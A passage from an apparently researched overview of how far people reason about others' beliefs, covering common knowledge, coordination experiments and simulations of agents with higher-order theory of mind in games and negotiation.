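Much of the gap between the two guessing games probably comes from how the answers are scored. A student who expects random guesses will answer 33.3 in the first game, which fits order 2. The same reasoning leads the student to answer 16.7 in the second game, which fits only order 1 because the limit for order 2 there is 11.1.

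Ring games may also prompt people to reason further, since the chain is easy to see. Students who had already played the ring games scored about 10 per cent higher in the e-ring games than students who played the e-ring games first. Among 48 students who showed little depth in the guessing and two-player games, 21 per cent reached order 4 in the ring games but 8 per cent did in the e-ring games.

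*Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) cites a correlation of only 0.10 between people's orders in ring games and in guessing games, from an earlier version of the Madrid study. So a person's order in one game poorly predicts their order in another, at least when they play against other people.

### Unable to go on, or expecting others to stop?

In the small ring, an order 2 player goes wrong when playing as Ann. She may be unable to work out how Bob will respond to Carol, or she may work it out easily but doubt that Bob has thought about Carol at all. Arad and Rubinstein thought that beliefs like this must explain the results of the 11–20 game, because the next step was too easy to have stopped people.

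In two experiments, people's choices depended on whom they thought they were facing, which suggests that many can reason further than they usually do. Chen and colleagues describe one in which Agranov and co-authors had people play against each other, against economics graduate students or against players who chose at random. In the other, Alaoui and Penta varied the opponents' degree subjects and test scores.

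Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, think it is premature to conclude that something besides difficulty limits people's depth of reasoning just because that depth changes with the opponent. People may try harder against a clever opponent, so their depth could change even if difficulty were the only limit.

#### Letting one player see the others' moves

Jin (2018), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, kept the opponents the same and changed the order of moves. Suppose Ann and Carol choose first, and Bob sees their choices before making his own. Ann no longer needs to trust Bob to predict Carol's choice, but she still has to work out Carol's best action, Bob's response to it and her own response to his. If Ann chose wrongly under the original order only because she doubted Bob's reasoning, she should now succeed.

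Jin tested 179 Berkeley undergraduates with four-player versions of both kinds of ring.

| Order when everyone moved at once | Students | Still failed at the next step | Succeeded at the next step | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| 3 | 39 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

By this test, about half of these students had reached the limit of their reasoning, and most of the others had stopped because of what they believed about their opponents. The order 2 students who succeeded also did much better on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers. About 95 per cent of students chose correctly when they moved second, so a player in Ann's position had little reason to worry that Bob would make a mistake.

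The students who succeeded may still have lacked the mind-reading ability to go further when everyone moved at once. When Bob can see Carol's choice, Ann does not have to think about what he believes Carol will do, so she might predict his response even if she could not reason about a choice he only expects. Jin therefore treats the number of students who failed as a minimum for the number who had reached the limit of their mind-reading.

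#### Doubting that others are rational

Friedenberg and colleagues reanalysed Kneeland's data to separate two limits. A player's rationality bound is the number of levels for which she is certain that others are rational, that they believe others are rational, and so on. Her cognitive bound is the number of levels for which she thinks that others have some method of playing (good or bad), that they think others have one, and so on.

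In one example, Ann and Bob play two games, and Ann has three actions in each. Her best action is A in the first game and C in the second, whatever Bob does. Bob's payoffs are the same in both games.

| | Ann: A | Ann: B | Ann: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob: A** | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| **Bob: B** | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| **Bob: C** | 0 | 16 | 16 |

If Bob is certain that Ann is rational, he plays A in the first game and B in the second. But suppose he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she will follow a lucky number instead and play C in the first game and B in the second. He should still play A in the first game, but in the second he should switch to C, which now gives him 16 on average, compared with 14.8 for B.

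Bob's choices are inconsistent with being certain that Ann is rational, so his rationality bound is only 1. But he switched from A to C because her payoffs changed, and he would have had no reason to do that unless he had thought about how she would choose. His cognitive bound is therefore at least 2.

Friedenberg and colleagues found that 38 per cent of Kneeland's participants had a cognitive bound of at least 4, and that more than half of this group had a lower rationality bound. Of the people with a rationality bound of 1 or 2, 47 per cent had a higher cognitive bound. Simulated players who made random errors did not produce the same pattern. These percentages come from an early draft. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) returns to the question with a test that also uses no separate measure of ability.

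A player with this kind of doubt weighs the chance that her opponent will choose badly. Her choice can therefore change with how damaging that mistake would be, even if she reasons just as far each time. This may be another reason the same person appears to be at different orders in different games.

#### Playing against rational computers

Chen and colleagues tried to remove all doubt about the opponent. They told students in Taiwan that they would play against computers that aimed to earn as much as possible, believed that every participant had the same aim, and believed that every participant believed the computers had this aim. In another part of the experiment, the same students played against choices that other students had already made. They analysed results from 293 people, who played ring games and two-person guessing games.

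In the guessing games, 16 per cent of the students reached order 4 against the human choices and 30 per cent did against computers, while the share at order 1 fell from 48 to 38 per cent. In the ring games, equilibrium choices rose by 10 to 15 percentage points in the positions where players had to think about someone else.

So some students could reason further than they did against people, but held back because of what they believed about those people. But when Chen and colleagues scored each student by the lower of their orders in the two kinds of game, about 70 per cent were still below order 3 against the computers. In the ring position that requires the most reasoning, 38 per cent of students chose the safest action, the one with the highest worst-case payoff, in both games. This is sensible for anyone who can't predict what the next player will do.

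Students' orders were also more consistent against computers. About 38 per cent showed the same order in both kinds of game, including 18 per cent who were at order 4 in both. Students' orders in the two kinds of game were more strongly related than chance would predict against computers, but not reliably so against human choices. Chen and colleagues conclude that a person's order varies between games partly because their beliefs about opponents differ.

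The instructions could have affected the results in either direction. They contain part of the reasoning the games require, which might teach some people how to solve the games and confuse others. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the same instructions to people who play against humans, which would show how much difference the wording makes.

#### Deciding whether another step is worth it

These experiments mostly treat ability as fixed, but people can choose how hard to think. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2016) propose that a player acts as if she weighs the value of another step of reasoning against the mental effort it takes, and continues as long as the value is at least as great. The effort depends on the person and the kind of game, while the value depends on the stakes. If she can reason further than she expects her opponent to, she responds to the level she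 expects the opponent to reach. Otherwise, her own stopping point determines her choice.

Alaoui and Penta tested their theory with a version of the 11–20 game in which players who ask for the same number each receive 10 extra tokens. The bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player was either 20 tokens or 80. The larger bonus doesn't change the chain of best responses, because 19 is still the best response to 20, 18 to 19, and so on. A player who always takes two steps would therefore ask for 18 either way. But people tended to ask for lower numbers when the bonus was larger, as the theory predicts.

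Deeper reasoning may not be the only explanation. A player who is unsure what the other will ask for gives up one token each time she lowers her request. That token matters less when the bonus is 80, so she might ask for less without reasoning any more deeply.

If depth depends on stakes, people may reason further in important decisions than they do for a few dollars in a laboratory. Friedenberg and colleagues argue that doubts about other people's rationality could still limit how far they reason. In their example, two executives think as hard as necessary about a deal, but one has reason to suspect from past dealings that the other does not always choose well. Thinking harder doesn't remove that suspicion, which may be correct.

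### Games and stories on the same scale

Level-k players attribute k − 1 nested mental states, and we can convert orders of rationality to levels of mind-reading in the same way. In Kneeland's four-player ring, a player at order 4 thinks that the second player believes that the third believes that the fourth wants the higher payoff. That is three nested mental states, or level 3. (The earlier game in which Ann and Bob deleted strategies gave only level 2 for order 4, because that count covered beliefs and left out what the last player wants.)

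| Evidence | Result | Level of mind-reading |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game (Nagel) | Many guesses near 33 or 22 | 0 or 1 |
| 11–20 game (Arad and Rubinstein) | 74% asked for 17, 18 or 19 | 0 to 2 |
| Ring games (Kneeland) | 44% reached order 3 or above | At least 2 |
| Ring games (Kneeland) | 22% reached order 4 or above | At least 3 |
| Games against computers (Chen and colleagues) | About 30% reached order 3 or above in both kinds of game | At least 2 |
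| Strict stories, without help (Wilson and colleagues) | 15% to 17% correct | 5 |
| Strict stories, with help (Wilson and colleagues) | 45% correct | 5 |

If adults can follow seven levels, there is a very large gap between that ability and the zero to two levels that most players use. The gap is smaller on the stricter story tests, where few people manage level 5 without help. Some people seem able to follow more levels than players normally use, but the studies tested different people, so they can't show how large the difference is for any one person.

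Games also demand more of people than story questions do. A story question states the whole chain of beliefs, so the reader only has to remember who knows what. A player has to realise that there is a chain, predict a choice at every step and work out the best response to it. This difference could make people appear to use fewer levels in games than in stories.

Ring games can also make people look like better mind-readers than they are. A person who plays as Ann can use Carol's payoffs to find Carol's best action, then find Bob's best response to that action, and then her own best response to Bob's. Each step is a simple calculation that doesn't require her to keep in mind what Bob believes about Carol. Her choices would fit order 3 even if she never thought about anyone's beliefs.

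## How do people coordinate without working through every level?

Common knowledge has endless levels, but most people can follow only a few without help and use even fewer in games. Yet they meet for lunch, keep to one side of the road and stop clapping at about the same time. Either this kind of coordination requires less than common knowledge, or people can reach common knowledge without working through every level.

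### A public event as a finite basis

The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the term "common knowledge" in *Convention* (1969), argued that a finite situation can support every level at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he distinguished what people actually believe from what they have reason to believe. Anyone who can add has reason to believe that 4,817 and 1 make 4,818, even if they have never thought about that sum. A person with a finite mind can therefore have reason to believe endlessly many things without thinking of each one.

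Suppose a student says in front of the whole class that the instructor will be late. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) gives four conditions for such an event to be a basis for common knowledge, following Cubitt and Sugden's reconstruction of Lewis. The last column applies the same conditions to a message sent to each student privately.

| Condition | Said aloud in class | Sent to every student privately |
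|---|---|---|
| If the event happens, everyone has a reason to believe it did | Met | Not met, because Ann sees only her own message |
| Anyone with a reason to believe it happened has a reason to believe that the others do too | Met | Not met, because a student who found out about the other messages couldn't assume that anyone else had |
| The event gives people a reason to believe the news | Met | Met |
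| People have a reason to expect others to draw the same conclusions from the event | Met | Met |

Ann heard the announcement, so she has a reason to believe the instructor will be late. She also has a reason to believe that Bob heard it and drew the same conclusion, which is level 1. Anyone in the room could work that out about anyone else, so Ann has a reason to believe that Bob can work it out about her, which is level 2. Repeating this step leads to level 3 and beyond, but nobody has to do so. If somebody asked Ann about level 6, she could answer by remembering that everyone was in the room.

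Small differences in how news arrives can matter more than its content. An email is close to an announcement if it lists all its recipients, but not if it hides them. Even with the list, someone may not have read it. Common ground doesn't have to come from an event. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two people who mutually believe that they are both pediatricians can treat what pediatricians know as common ground.

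Lewis later called his term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what people share in this way may not be knowledge, or even true. If the student in class was joking, everyone still has the same reasons to believe the news at every level, and they may all be late.

### Asking for less than certainty

Michael Chwe, whose *Rational Ritual* (2001) is about how ceremonies and advertisements create common knowledge, relaxes the definition in several ways. People might be highly confident instead of certain, stop after two or three levels, or rely on a cue such as eye contact because they have learned that it usually works.

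Theory gives good support for relying on high confidence, provided that it extends to every order, as common p-belief requires. Stopping after two or three levels is harder to defend. In the electronic mail game, exact reasoners hunt hare at any finite order, so stopping early helps only if each player expects the other to stop too. Eye contact, by contrast, can meet Lewis's conditions. When Ann and Bob look at each other, each sees the other looking back. If Ann watches Bob from behind a tree, she learns what he is doing, but he has no reason to believe anything about her.

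Bozdag and Roy discuss an example by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, which suggests that people can't be certain at every level even when a fact is in plain view. Roman and Columba are on a game show and can see each other's faces. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with another boat. If the new mast is taller and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the mast is not taller, pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, so it seems completely public that they should press.

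But nobody can judge height exactly. Suppose a mast that looks a certain height to one of them may look 10 cm shorter to the other. It looks 300 cm tall to Roman, so for all he knows it looks 290 cm tall to Columba. If it did, for all she knew it would look 280 cm tall to him. After 20 such steps the height is down to 100 cm. So it isn't common knowledge that the mast is taller than the toy's, even if both reason perfectly.

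Bozdag and Roy reply that Lewis's account survives because someone can have a reason to believe something without ruling out the opposite. Roman can't exclude 290 cm, but he has no reason to believe that the mast is 290 cm tall, so the chain of possibilities doesn't supply reasons for belief. Their argument shows that the two claims are consistent, but it assumes without proving that a shared view of the stage gives both players a reason to believe that the mast is taller.

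Reasons are weaker than knowledge, so whether they justify an action depends on the stakes. Roman gains $1,000 if he and Columba both press and loses $100 if only he does, so he should press if he thinks the chance that she will press is above 1 in 11. If pressing alone lost him $10,000, that chance would have to be above 10 in 11, and a public fact might not make him that confident.

### What stands out, and what "we" should do

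People can learn what the situation is from a public event and still have several ways to coordinate. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a husband and wife lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. If the store has four floors, there are four equilibria in plain actions, one for each floor where they could meet. If they try to predict each other, they face the same regress as in the Stag Hunt. Schelling argues that each will look for a focal point, a place so obvious that both will be sure it is obvious to both. If they both love cappuccino, it may be the coffee bar.

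A focal point works at any depth of reasoning. Suppose level-0 shoppers go to the coffee bar more often than anywhere else because it comes to mind first. Level-1 players, and everyone above them, then do best to go there too, so the spouses can find each other even if one reasons through many more levels than the other. They will fail if a different place stands out to each of them, for instance if she remembers the toy department, where they once found each other. In the Stag Hunt, the stag stands out as the better prize and the hare as the safer one, so salience alone may not settle the choice.

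The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed team reasoning, in which Ann asks "What should we do?" rather than "What will Bob do, and what should I do in response?" She finds the combination of actions that is best for the pair and does her part. In the Stag Hunt, she can conclude that she should hunt stag without predicting what Bob will do. She also cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where no focal point could make cooperation a best response, because the pair earns 2 in total if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and nothing if neither does.

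Ann still has to wonder whether Bob is asking the same question. Suppose each hunter reasons as a team member with probability w and otherwise hunts hare. If team members hunt stag, a hunter earns w(2.2w − 1.2) on average. This is better than the 0 from always hunting hare only if w is above 6/11, the same threshold as before. Unlike ordinary best-response reasoning, team reasoning gives players a reason to choose stag over hare when both think as a team, but it can't make either confident that the other is thinking that way. Sugden therefore has people act as team members only when they have reason to expect the same of the others. A public event could provide that reason.

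### Public news in the laboratory

If people have a sense of what is public, they should take more risks after an announcement than after private messages. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested this by having people choose between working alone and the riskier option of working with a partner. They varied how the two partners learned the payoffs. With private knowledge, each heard separately. With shared knowledge, a messenger told both, and a participant could also learn something about what the partner knew. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker broadcast the payoffs. The four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

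Medical Xpress (2015) reports that about 15 per cent of people tried to cooperate when they had private knowledge, about half when they had shared knowledge, and even more when the loudspeaker was used. Peters and colleagues repeated the test in 2019 with 247 people, after excluding another 345. The share who chose to work together rose from 39 per cent at the lowest level of knowledge to 43 and 55 per cent at the next two, and to 70 per cent with common knowledge. The overall trend was reliable, but if the four groups were about equal in size, the last rise, from 55 to 70 per cent, could be due to chance. The replication is therefore stronger evidence that cooperation rises with knowledge than that common knowledge produces a special jump.

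The loudspeaker and the messenger differ in clarity as well as publicity. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) point out in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* that a broadcast is easy to understand, while a message about who knows what takes long and confusing sentences at higher orders. They add that attempts to coordinate in the 2014 experiments did not vary with the payoffs. Someone who compared the chance of success with a threshold should have cared about the payoffs, so people may have been following a simpler rule.

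That rule might involve no thought about other minds at all. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, compare it to the way coral releases its eggs and sperm at the full moon. All the coral responds to the same public signal without inferring anything from it. People might likewise feel a direct urge to join in when they hear a loudspeaker.

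De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people connect publicity with nested beliefs by asking about the beliefs directly. In their first study, 60 people read stories about Edward and Sally. In one version, both see a car crash while talking in their garden. In another, Edward sees it alone, and Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and that Edward saw it. In a third, the roommate then tells Edward about that conversation. Readers rated how certain they were that Edward had thoughts such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash" (level 2 for Edward) and longer ones at levels 4 and 6.

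When the crash was public, ratings averaged about 88 out of 100 for the crash itself and 76, 74 and 73 for levels 2, 4 and 6. The small decline from level 2 to level 6 contrasts with the steep drop on strict story questions. In the other versions, people were much less sure of the deep levels. People who see that an event is public seem to accept the deep levels because of how the event happened, without working through each level.

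The researchers then showed people a sentence with 18 levels, too many for anyone to be expected to follow, and asked whether it was justified. In the public version, 63 per cent agreed that Edward and Sally would know about each other's knowledge however many levels one added. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see someone spill coffee. When the guards stood in the open and saw each other looking, 90 per cent agreed, compared with 18 per cent when each guard saw the spill from a separate aisle.

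These results fit Lewis's account well, since people judged that reasons existed for beliefs they couldn't hold in mind. They also show that people's sense of publicity can be wrong. Even when neither guard could see the other, people gave ratings of 30 to 36 to nested beliefs that had no basis. While designing the studies, two of the three researchers similarly credited a character with a level of belief that the story did not support, until the third noticed the mistake. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such errors could contribute to problems ranging from awkward remarks to bank runs, but they did not test this.

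Nobody in these two studies played a game, and the people in the other experiments, who chose whether to work together, did not have to report nested beliefs. Separate experiments therefore link public news to cooperation and public events to judgements about deeply nested beliefs, but neither set shows that people cooperate because they make those judgements.

### Following a glance

Some cues influence cooperation without being public. Landes, Howe and Kashima (2021), in *A hierarchy of mindreading strategies in joint action participation*, studied one such cue, gaze, in four experiments with 962 people. Participants played either a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma, and hunting stag was the cooperative choice in both. Before choosing, they watched a computer-generated face glance at a picture of a stag or a hare. There was no partner, but participants believed that the face copied the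 eye movements of a real one, who could use them to deceive.

In their Stag Hunt, players scored 10 points for hunting stag together and nothing for hunting it alone. Hunting hare earned 8 points if the partner chose stag and 6 otherwise, so stag was the better choice only if the partner was more than 75 per cent likely to choose it. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, hare always earned more. The table shows the probability that a typical participant would hunt stag with an untrustworthy-looking partner, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical models.

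| What participants were told | Prisoner's Dilemma: glance at hare | Prisoner's Dilemma: glance at stag | Stag Hunt: glance at hare | Stag Hunt: glance at stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glance is the partner's own | 20% | 59% | 17% | 87% |
| The same, in a repeat of the experiment | 16% | 72% | 15% | 95% |
| The eye-tracker was broken, so the glance means nothing | 19% | 34% | 42% | 66% |
| This partner has often glanced at the stag and then chosen hare | 10% | 22% | 19% | 38% |

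Participants followed a partner's glance less readily in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the partner had a reason to deceive them, and when the partner had a bad record, so they were doing more than copying it. But a glance at the stag still influenced them when they had been told it was meaningless. Landes and colleagues conclude that some people read intentions from a gaze automatically, without reasoning about what the partner thinks.

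That is one explanation, but a glance can also simply draw attention to one of two pictures, which would require no mind-reading. The researchers number the strategies 0 (ignoring the partner), 1 (trusting the signal) and 2 (weighing the signal against the partner's incentives and reliability). These numbers are not levels of nesting, and each participant saw too few conditions for anyone to tell which strategy that person used. The participant saw the partner's eyes, but the partner could not see the participant, so the glance was not eye contact. The study is therefore about how people read a one-way signal, not how they recognise a public event.

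Someone who follows a worthless signal and hunts stag in this Prisoner's Dilemma gives up 2 points if the partner also hunts stag and 6 if the partner does not.

### Mistaking shared knowledge for common knowledge

Bolander and colleagues designed a game in which treating a fact as public hurts the players. Two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they would like to meet in the canteen. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go to their offices. Going to different places is much worse than meeting in the canteen or both going to their offices.

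Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that there is time for coffee, but the colleague may not arrive until 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are early enough, but not that the colleague knows it. Each ten minutes earlier adds one more level of knowledge about what the other knows, but no arrival time makes it common knowledge that both are in time. The two can be sure of going to the same place only if they always go to the office.

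In the main experiment, 680 people played up to ten rounds online. A separate group of 122 students played longer versions without pay. Online players started with a $10 bonus, and after each choice they stated how certain they were that their colleague had chosen the same. A player who was very certain lost one cent if both went to the canteen, two cents if both went to their offices, and $9.21 if they chose differently. Two players who always chose the office and said they were very certain would each have kept $9.80, but the average bonus was $2.36.

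About half the players who arrived at 8:50 went to the canteen, as did about 90 per cent of those who arrived at 8:40. When one of a pair arrived at 8:50, the two ended up in different places almost half the time. Players did not move towards the all-office plan as they gained experience.

These choices alone do not prove anyone was confused. If nearly everyone goes to the canteen at 8:30 and half do at 8:50, a player who arrives at 8:40 will find the colleague there about three times in four, so the canteen is the better bet. Nobody could have brought about the all-office plan alone, and reasoning further than one's colleague would not have helped. But overconfidence did cost money. At those odds, a player who claimed to be very certain at 8:40 would lose an average of about $2.31 a round, compared with about 87 cents for one who admitted to being very uncertain.

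The answers people gave after the game are better evidence of a mistake. Bolander and colleagues asked what time it would be safe to go to the canteen if the two could agree on a time beforehand. An agreement removes any doubt about how the colleague reasons, yet fewer than 4 per cent correctly said there is no such time. About three quarters chose a time from 8:30 to 8:50. Asked about 8:10, 89 per cent said it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, though some probably took "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

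The harm from this mistake depends on how often two people end up on opposite sides of the line they treat as safe. In the canteen game, any cut-off before 9:00 that sometimes allows coffee puts the players on opposite sides in one sixth of the possible pairs of arrival times, and they lose a lot each time. In the electronic mail game, few messages get lost, so this would rarely happen, and two hunters who treated one delivered message as public would do much better than two exact reasoners.

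## When does deeper mind-reading pay, and does it help cooperation?

In the electronic mail game, two hunters who lose count of their messages do better than two who count exactly, so extra levels of reasoning can hurt a group. An individual may still gain by reasoning more deeply than a partner, even if both would be better off with less depth. Experiments with people can't easily separate the effect on the individual from the effect on the group, because people who read minds well may also have better memories or more practice. A researcher can set each simulated agent's depth and leave everything else unchanged.

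### Agents that simulate each other

*How much does it help to know what she knows you know* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) began a series of simulations. Its simplest agent, of order 0, attributes no beliefs to its opponent. It predicts that the opponent will repeat past moves, and it plays the best response. An order-1 agent can make the same prediction, but it also makes a second one by working out what it would do in the opponent's place as an order-0 agent. An order-2 agent adds a third by simulating an order-1 opponent, and so on. These orders match the levels of mind-reading used so far.

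An agent doesn't know its opponent's order, so it learns how far to trust each simulation. It keeps a confidence c in each one, starting at 0. If the simulation predicts the opponent's move correctly, c rises to (1 − λ)c + λ, where λ is a learning speed between 0 and 1, unless a shallower simulation made the same prediction. In that case c stays the same, which makes agents less likely to overestimate their opponents. If the prediction is wrong, c falls to (1 − λ)c. To choose a move, an order-1 agent multiplies the probabilities it formed from past moves by 1 − c, then adds c to the probability of the move it predicted.

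Suppose Ann, an order-1 agent, plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob, an order-0 agent. Both have a learning speed of 0.6 and start by thinking every move equally likely.

| Round | What Ann expects from Bob's past moves | What her simulation of Bob predicts | Her confidence in the simulation | Ann plays | Bob plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All moves equally likely | Nothing definite | 0 | Rock | Rock |
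| 2 | Rock (73%) | Paper | 0 | Paper | Paper |
| 3 | Paper (65%) | Scissors | 0.6 | Rock | Scissors |

After both happen to play rock in round 1, each thinks it 73 per cent likely that the other will play rock again, so Bob switches to paper in round 2. Ann's simulation of Bob predicts this, but she has no confidence in it yet, so she goes by his past moves and also plays paper. The correct prediction raises her confidence to 0.6. In round 3, Bob expects paper again and plays scissors. If Ann still went only by his past moves, she would play scissors too and tie. With the simulation, she thinks scissors 62 per cent likely, paper 26 per cent and rock 12 per cent, so she plays rock and wins.

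An order-2 Bob who trusted his deepest simulation would have predicted Ann's rock and played paper. An order-3 Ann would have answered with scissors, the same move an order-0 Ann would have played. A game with three moves allows only three different predictions, so simulations beyond order 2 start to repeat lower-order ones.

### What an extra order earns in competition

To test whether the number of moves limited deeper agents, de Weerd and colleagues added a version with five moves in which each move still loses to exactly one other. In a second five-move version, rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, each move loses to two others, so an opponent's best response is harder to predict. In the fourth game, Limited Bidding, each player has five tokens, worth 1 to 5, and plays one per round. The higher token wins the round, and each token can be used only once, so players have to plan ahead.

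The researchers matched each agent with an opponent one order below it, at every combination of learning speeds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. Scores run from −1, the worst possible result, to 1, the best.

| Game | Order 1 against order 0 | Order 2 against order 1 | Order 3 against order 2 | Order 4 against order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Wins by slightly less | Wins by a small margin, and scores above 0.5 only if the opponent never learns | No advantage, and the faster learner wins |
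| Five moves, each losing to one other | Wins | Wins | Wins by a small margin | No advantage, and the faster learner wins |
| Five moves, each losing to two others | Usually wins, by less | Wins if its learning speed is above 0.7, but can lose if it learns slowly | Does well against slow learners and badly against fast ones | Very small advantage |
| Limited Bidding | Wins if its learning speed is above 0.08 | Wins if its learning speed is above 0.12, but scores 0.13 less than order 1 does against order 0 | Barely wins, and scores above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns | No advantage |

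Two extra moves did not restore the advantage of order 3, so the gains must shrink for some other reason. The researchers' explanation is that an order-2 agent becomes hard to predict when it meets a deeper one. Both agents start by playing as if they were order 0, then grow confident in their order-1 predictions and later in their order-2 ones. Once the order-3 agent also plays at order 2, all of the order-2 agent's predictions fail. The order-2 agent loses confidence in them and goes back to playing as if it were order 0. When the order-3 agent adjusts to that, the order-2 agent's predictions become accurate again. The order-2 agent never understands what the order-3 agent is doing, but it is difficult to exploit because it keeps changing its strategy.

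Deeper mind-reading doesn't help against an opponent who chooses at random, because random moves can't be predicted. The simulated agents always play whatever they think best, which makes them easier to predict than an opponent who sometimes does something else. The simulations could therefore overstate how much depth helps against people. In tests with simple games such as rock-paper-scissors, agents seemed to benefit more from remembering a longer history of the opponent's moves than from simulating the opponent's mind. In Limited Bidding, however, mind-reading had benefits that memory did not.

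Deeper mind-reading doesn't increase the players' combined payoff in any of these games, because one player's winnings are always the other's losses. The total is zero whether both agents are order-0 or order-2.

### A shared code

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game* (2015), simulated a purely cooperative game, in which both players get the same payoff. A sender and a receiver each start with a token in the centre of a three-by-three grid, and only the sender knows where both tokens should end up. The sender moves first and can tell the receiver where to go only through those moves. Afterwards both learn whether they succeeded, but if they failed, the receiver still doesn't know which tile was right.

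If the tiles are numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, the tokens start on tile 5. Suppose the receiver should go to tile 3. The sender moves right, up, left and left, finishing on his own target, tile 1. The receiver has never seen this message and goes to tile 6.

An order-0 sender concludes that the message makes the receiver go to tile 6, and will use it for that in future. An order-0 receiver concludes that the message can mean anything except tile 6, so the two will misunderstand each other. An order-1 receiver does better because she works out that the sender will now use the message for tile 6, so their failure gives them a shared signal. But if the sender is also order 1, he simulates an order-0 receiver who will avoid tile 6, so they may misunderstand each other again, like two people in a corridor who step aside in the same direction.

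The table shows the average number of failed attempts before a pair succeeded with all 56 combinations of targets. When choosing between equally promising messages, the sender prefers the shortest in one setting and a short message that passes through the receiver's target in the other.

| Sender | Shortest message: receiver of order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Message through the target: receiver of order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
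|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 771 | 49 | 290 | 776 | 7 | 109 |
| Order 1 | 221 | 139 | 108 | 225 | 85 | 13 |
| Order 2 | 258 | 52 | 144 | 249 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the receiver one order of theory of mind cuts failures from 771 to 49, the best result for any pair in the first setting. Failures rise to 139 if the sender then gains an order as well, and to 290 if the receiver gains a second order instead. An agent does best when it reasons exactly one order above its partner, so improving one agent's theory of mind can make a well-matched pair fail more often.

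In the second setting, an order-2 sender and an order-1 receiver never fail, even with messages they have not used before. The sender works out how the receiver will read each message. If he moves right, up, left and left, she can rule out tile 2, because a shorter route to tile 1 passes through it, but she can't tell whether he means tile 3 or tile 6. If he moves up, right, left and left, only tile 3 makes sense, so he chooses this route.

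This works because the receiver assumes that the sender prefers the same messages she would, and the simulation makes that assumption true. Without this shared preference, second-order theory of mind brought no further benefit. People may have such preferences, since De Ruiter and co-authors found that human pairs succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time in an ordinary version of the game. But de Weerd and colleagues expect theory of mind to matter only while a pair is setting up its code. Once both players associate a message with a target, they have an equilibrium that they can maintain from memory.

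### Bargaining over a larger pie

Two negotiators can often both gain from a deal, but each wants the larger share. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) simulates this with Colored Trails, a board game in which two players trade coloured chips. A player needs a chip of the right colour for each tile they step on. Players score 100 points for each step towards their goal, 500 more for reaching it, and 50 for each unused chip. Neither knows the other's goal. They take turns making offers until one accepts or withdraws, and each offer takes one point from both players.

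Two order-0 agents usually gain from trading, but each gains more by being stubborn. A stubborn agent never learns and repeats its first offer until the other gives in. If both do this, they usually gain nothing and end up worse off for having bargained. An order-1 agent that responds to a stubborn order-0 agent's first offer prevents this failure and raises the combined gain by looking for a trade that both can accept, but its stubborn partner gets most of the benefit.

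Deeper mind-readers can also miss a deal that shallower agents would have made. An order-1 agent assumes that its partner learns at the same speed as it does. If it learns slowly (a speed of 0.4 or less) and has to make the first offer to an order-0 agent, it concludes that the partner will be too stubborn to be worth bargaining with. It withdraws immediately, and both score zero.

Second-order mind-reading helps an agent only if its partner is at least order 1. Against an order-0 partner, an order-2 agent does no better than an order-1 agent. Against an order-1 partner, it usually gets the larger share, regardless of who makes the first offer or how fast either agent learns. It anticipates that the partner will try to infer its goal from its offers, so it can choose offers that communicate what it wants. Two order-2 agents generally split the gains roughly evenly.

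De Weerd and colleagues found no additional advantage beyond second-order theory of mind in an earlier version with single offers. Their 2022 follow-up, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, varied how much changed from one negotiation to the next. When little changed, mind-reading added little, because agents without theory of mind could learn from experience which offers their partners would accept. That experience was a poor guide when more features of the situation kept changing, and agents that could reason about their partners' goals did better.

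Unpredictability can therefore make mind-reading more or less useful, depending on its source. Mind-reading is less useful when an opponent might equally well choose either of two moves, as in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, because even a correct model of the opponent's beliefs doesn't show which move they will choose. It becomes more useful when the situation changes, because goals and beliefs still explain behaviour when past behaviour no longer predicts it.

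### How much depth does selection favour?

Deep reasoners that have an advantage in a single contest may not spread through a population, because they meet more of their own kind as they become more common. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?*, simulated how such a population changes, using agents much like those above. Types became more common if they scored above the population's average and rarer if they scored below it.

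Their results differed between two games. In hide-and-seek, which is purely competitive, only the agents with the highest order survived. In the battle of the sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one, the population settled at two thirds order-2 agents and one third order-1 agents, according to de Weerd and colleagues' summary.

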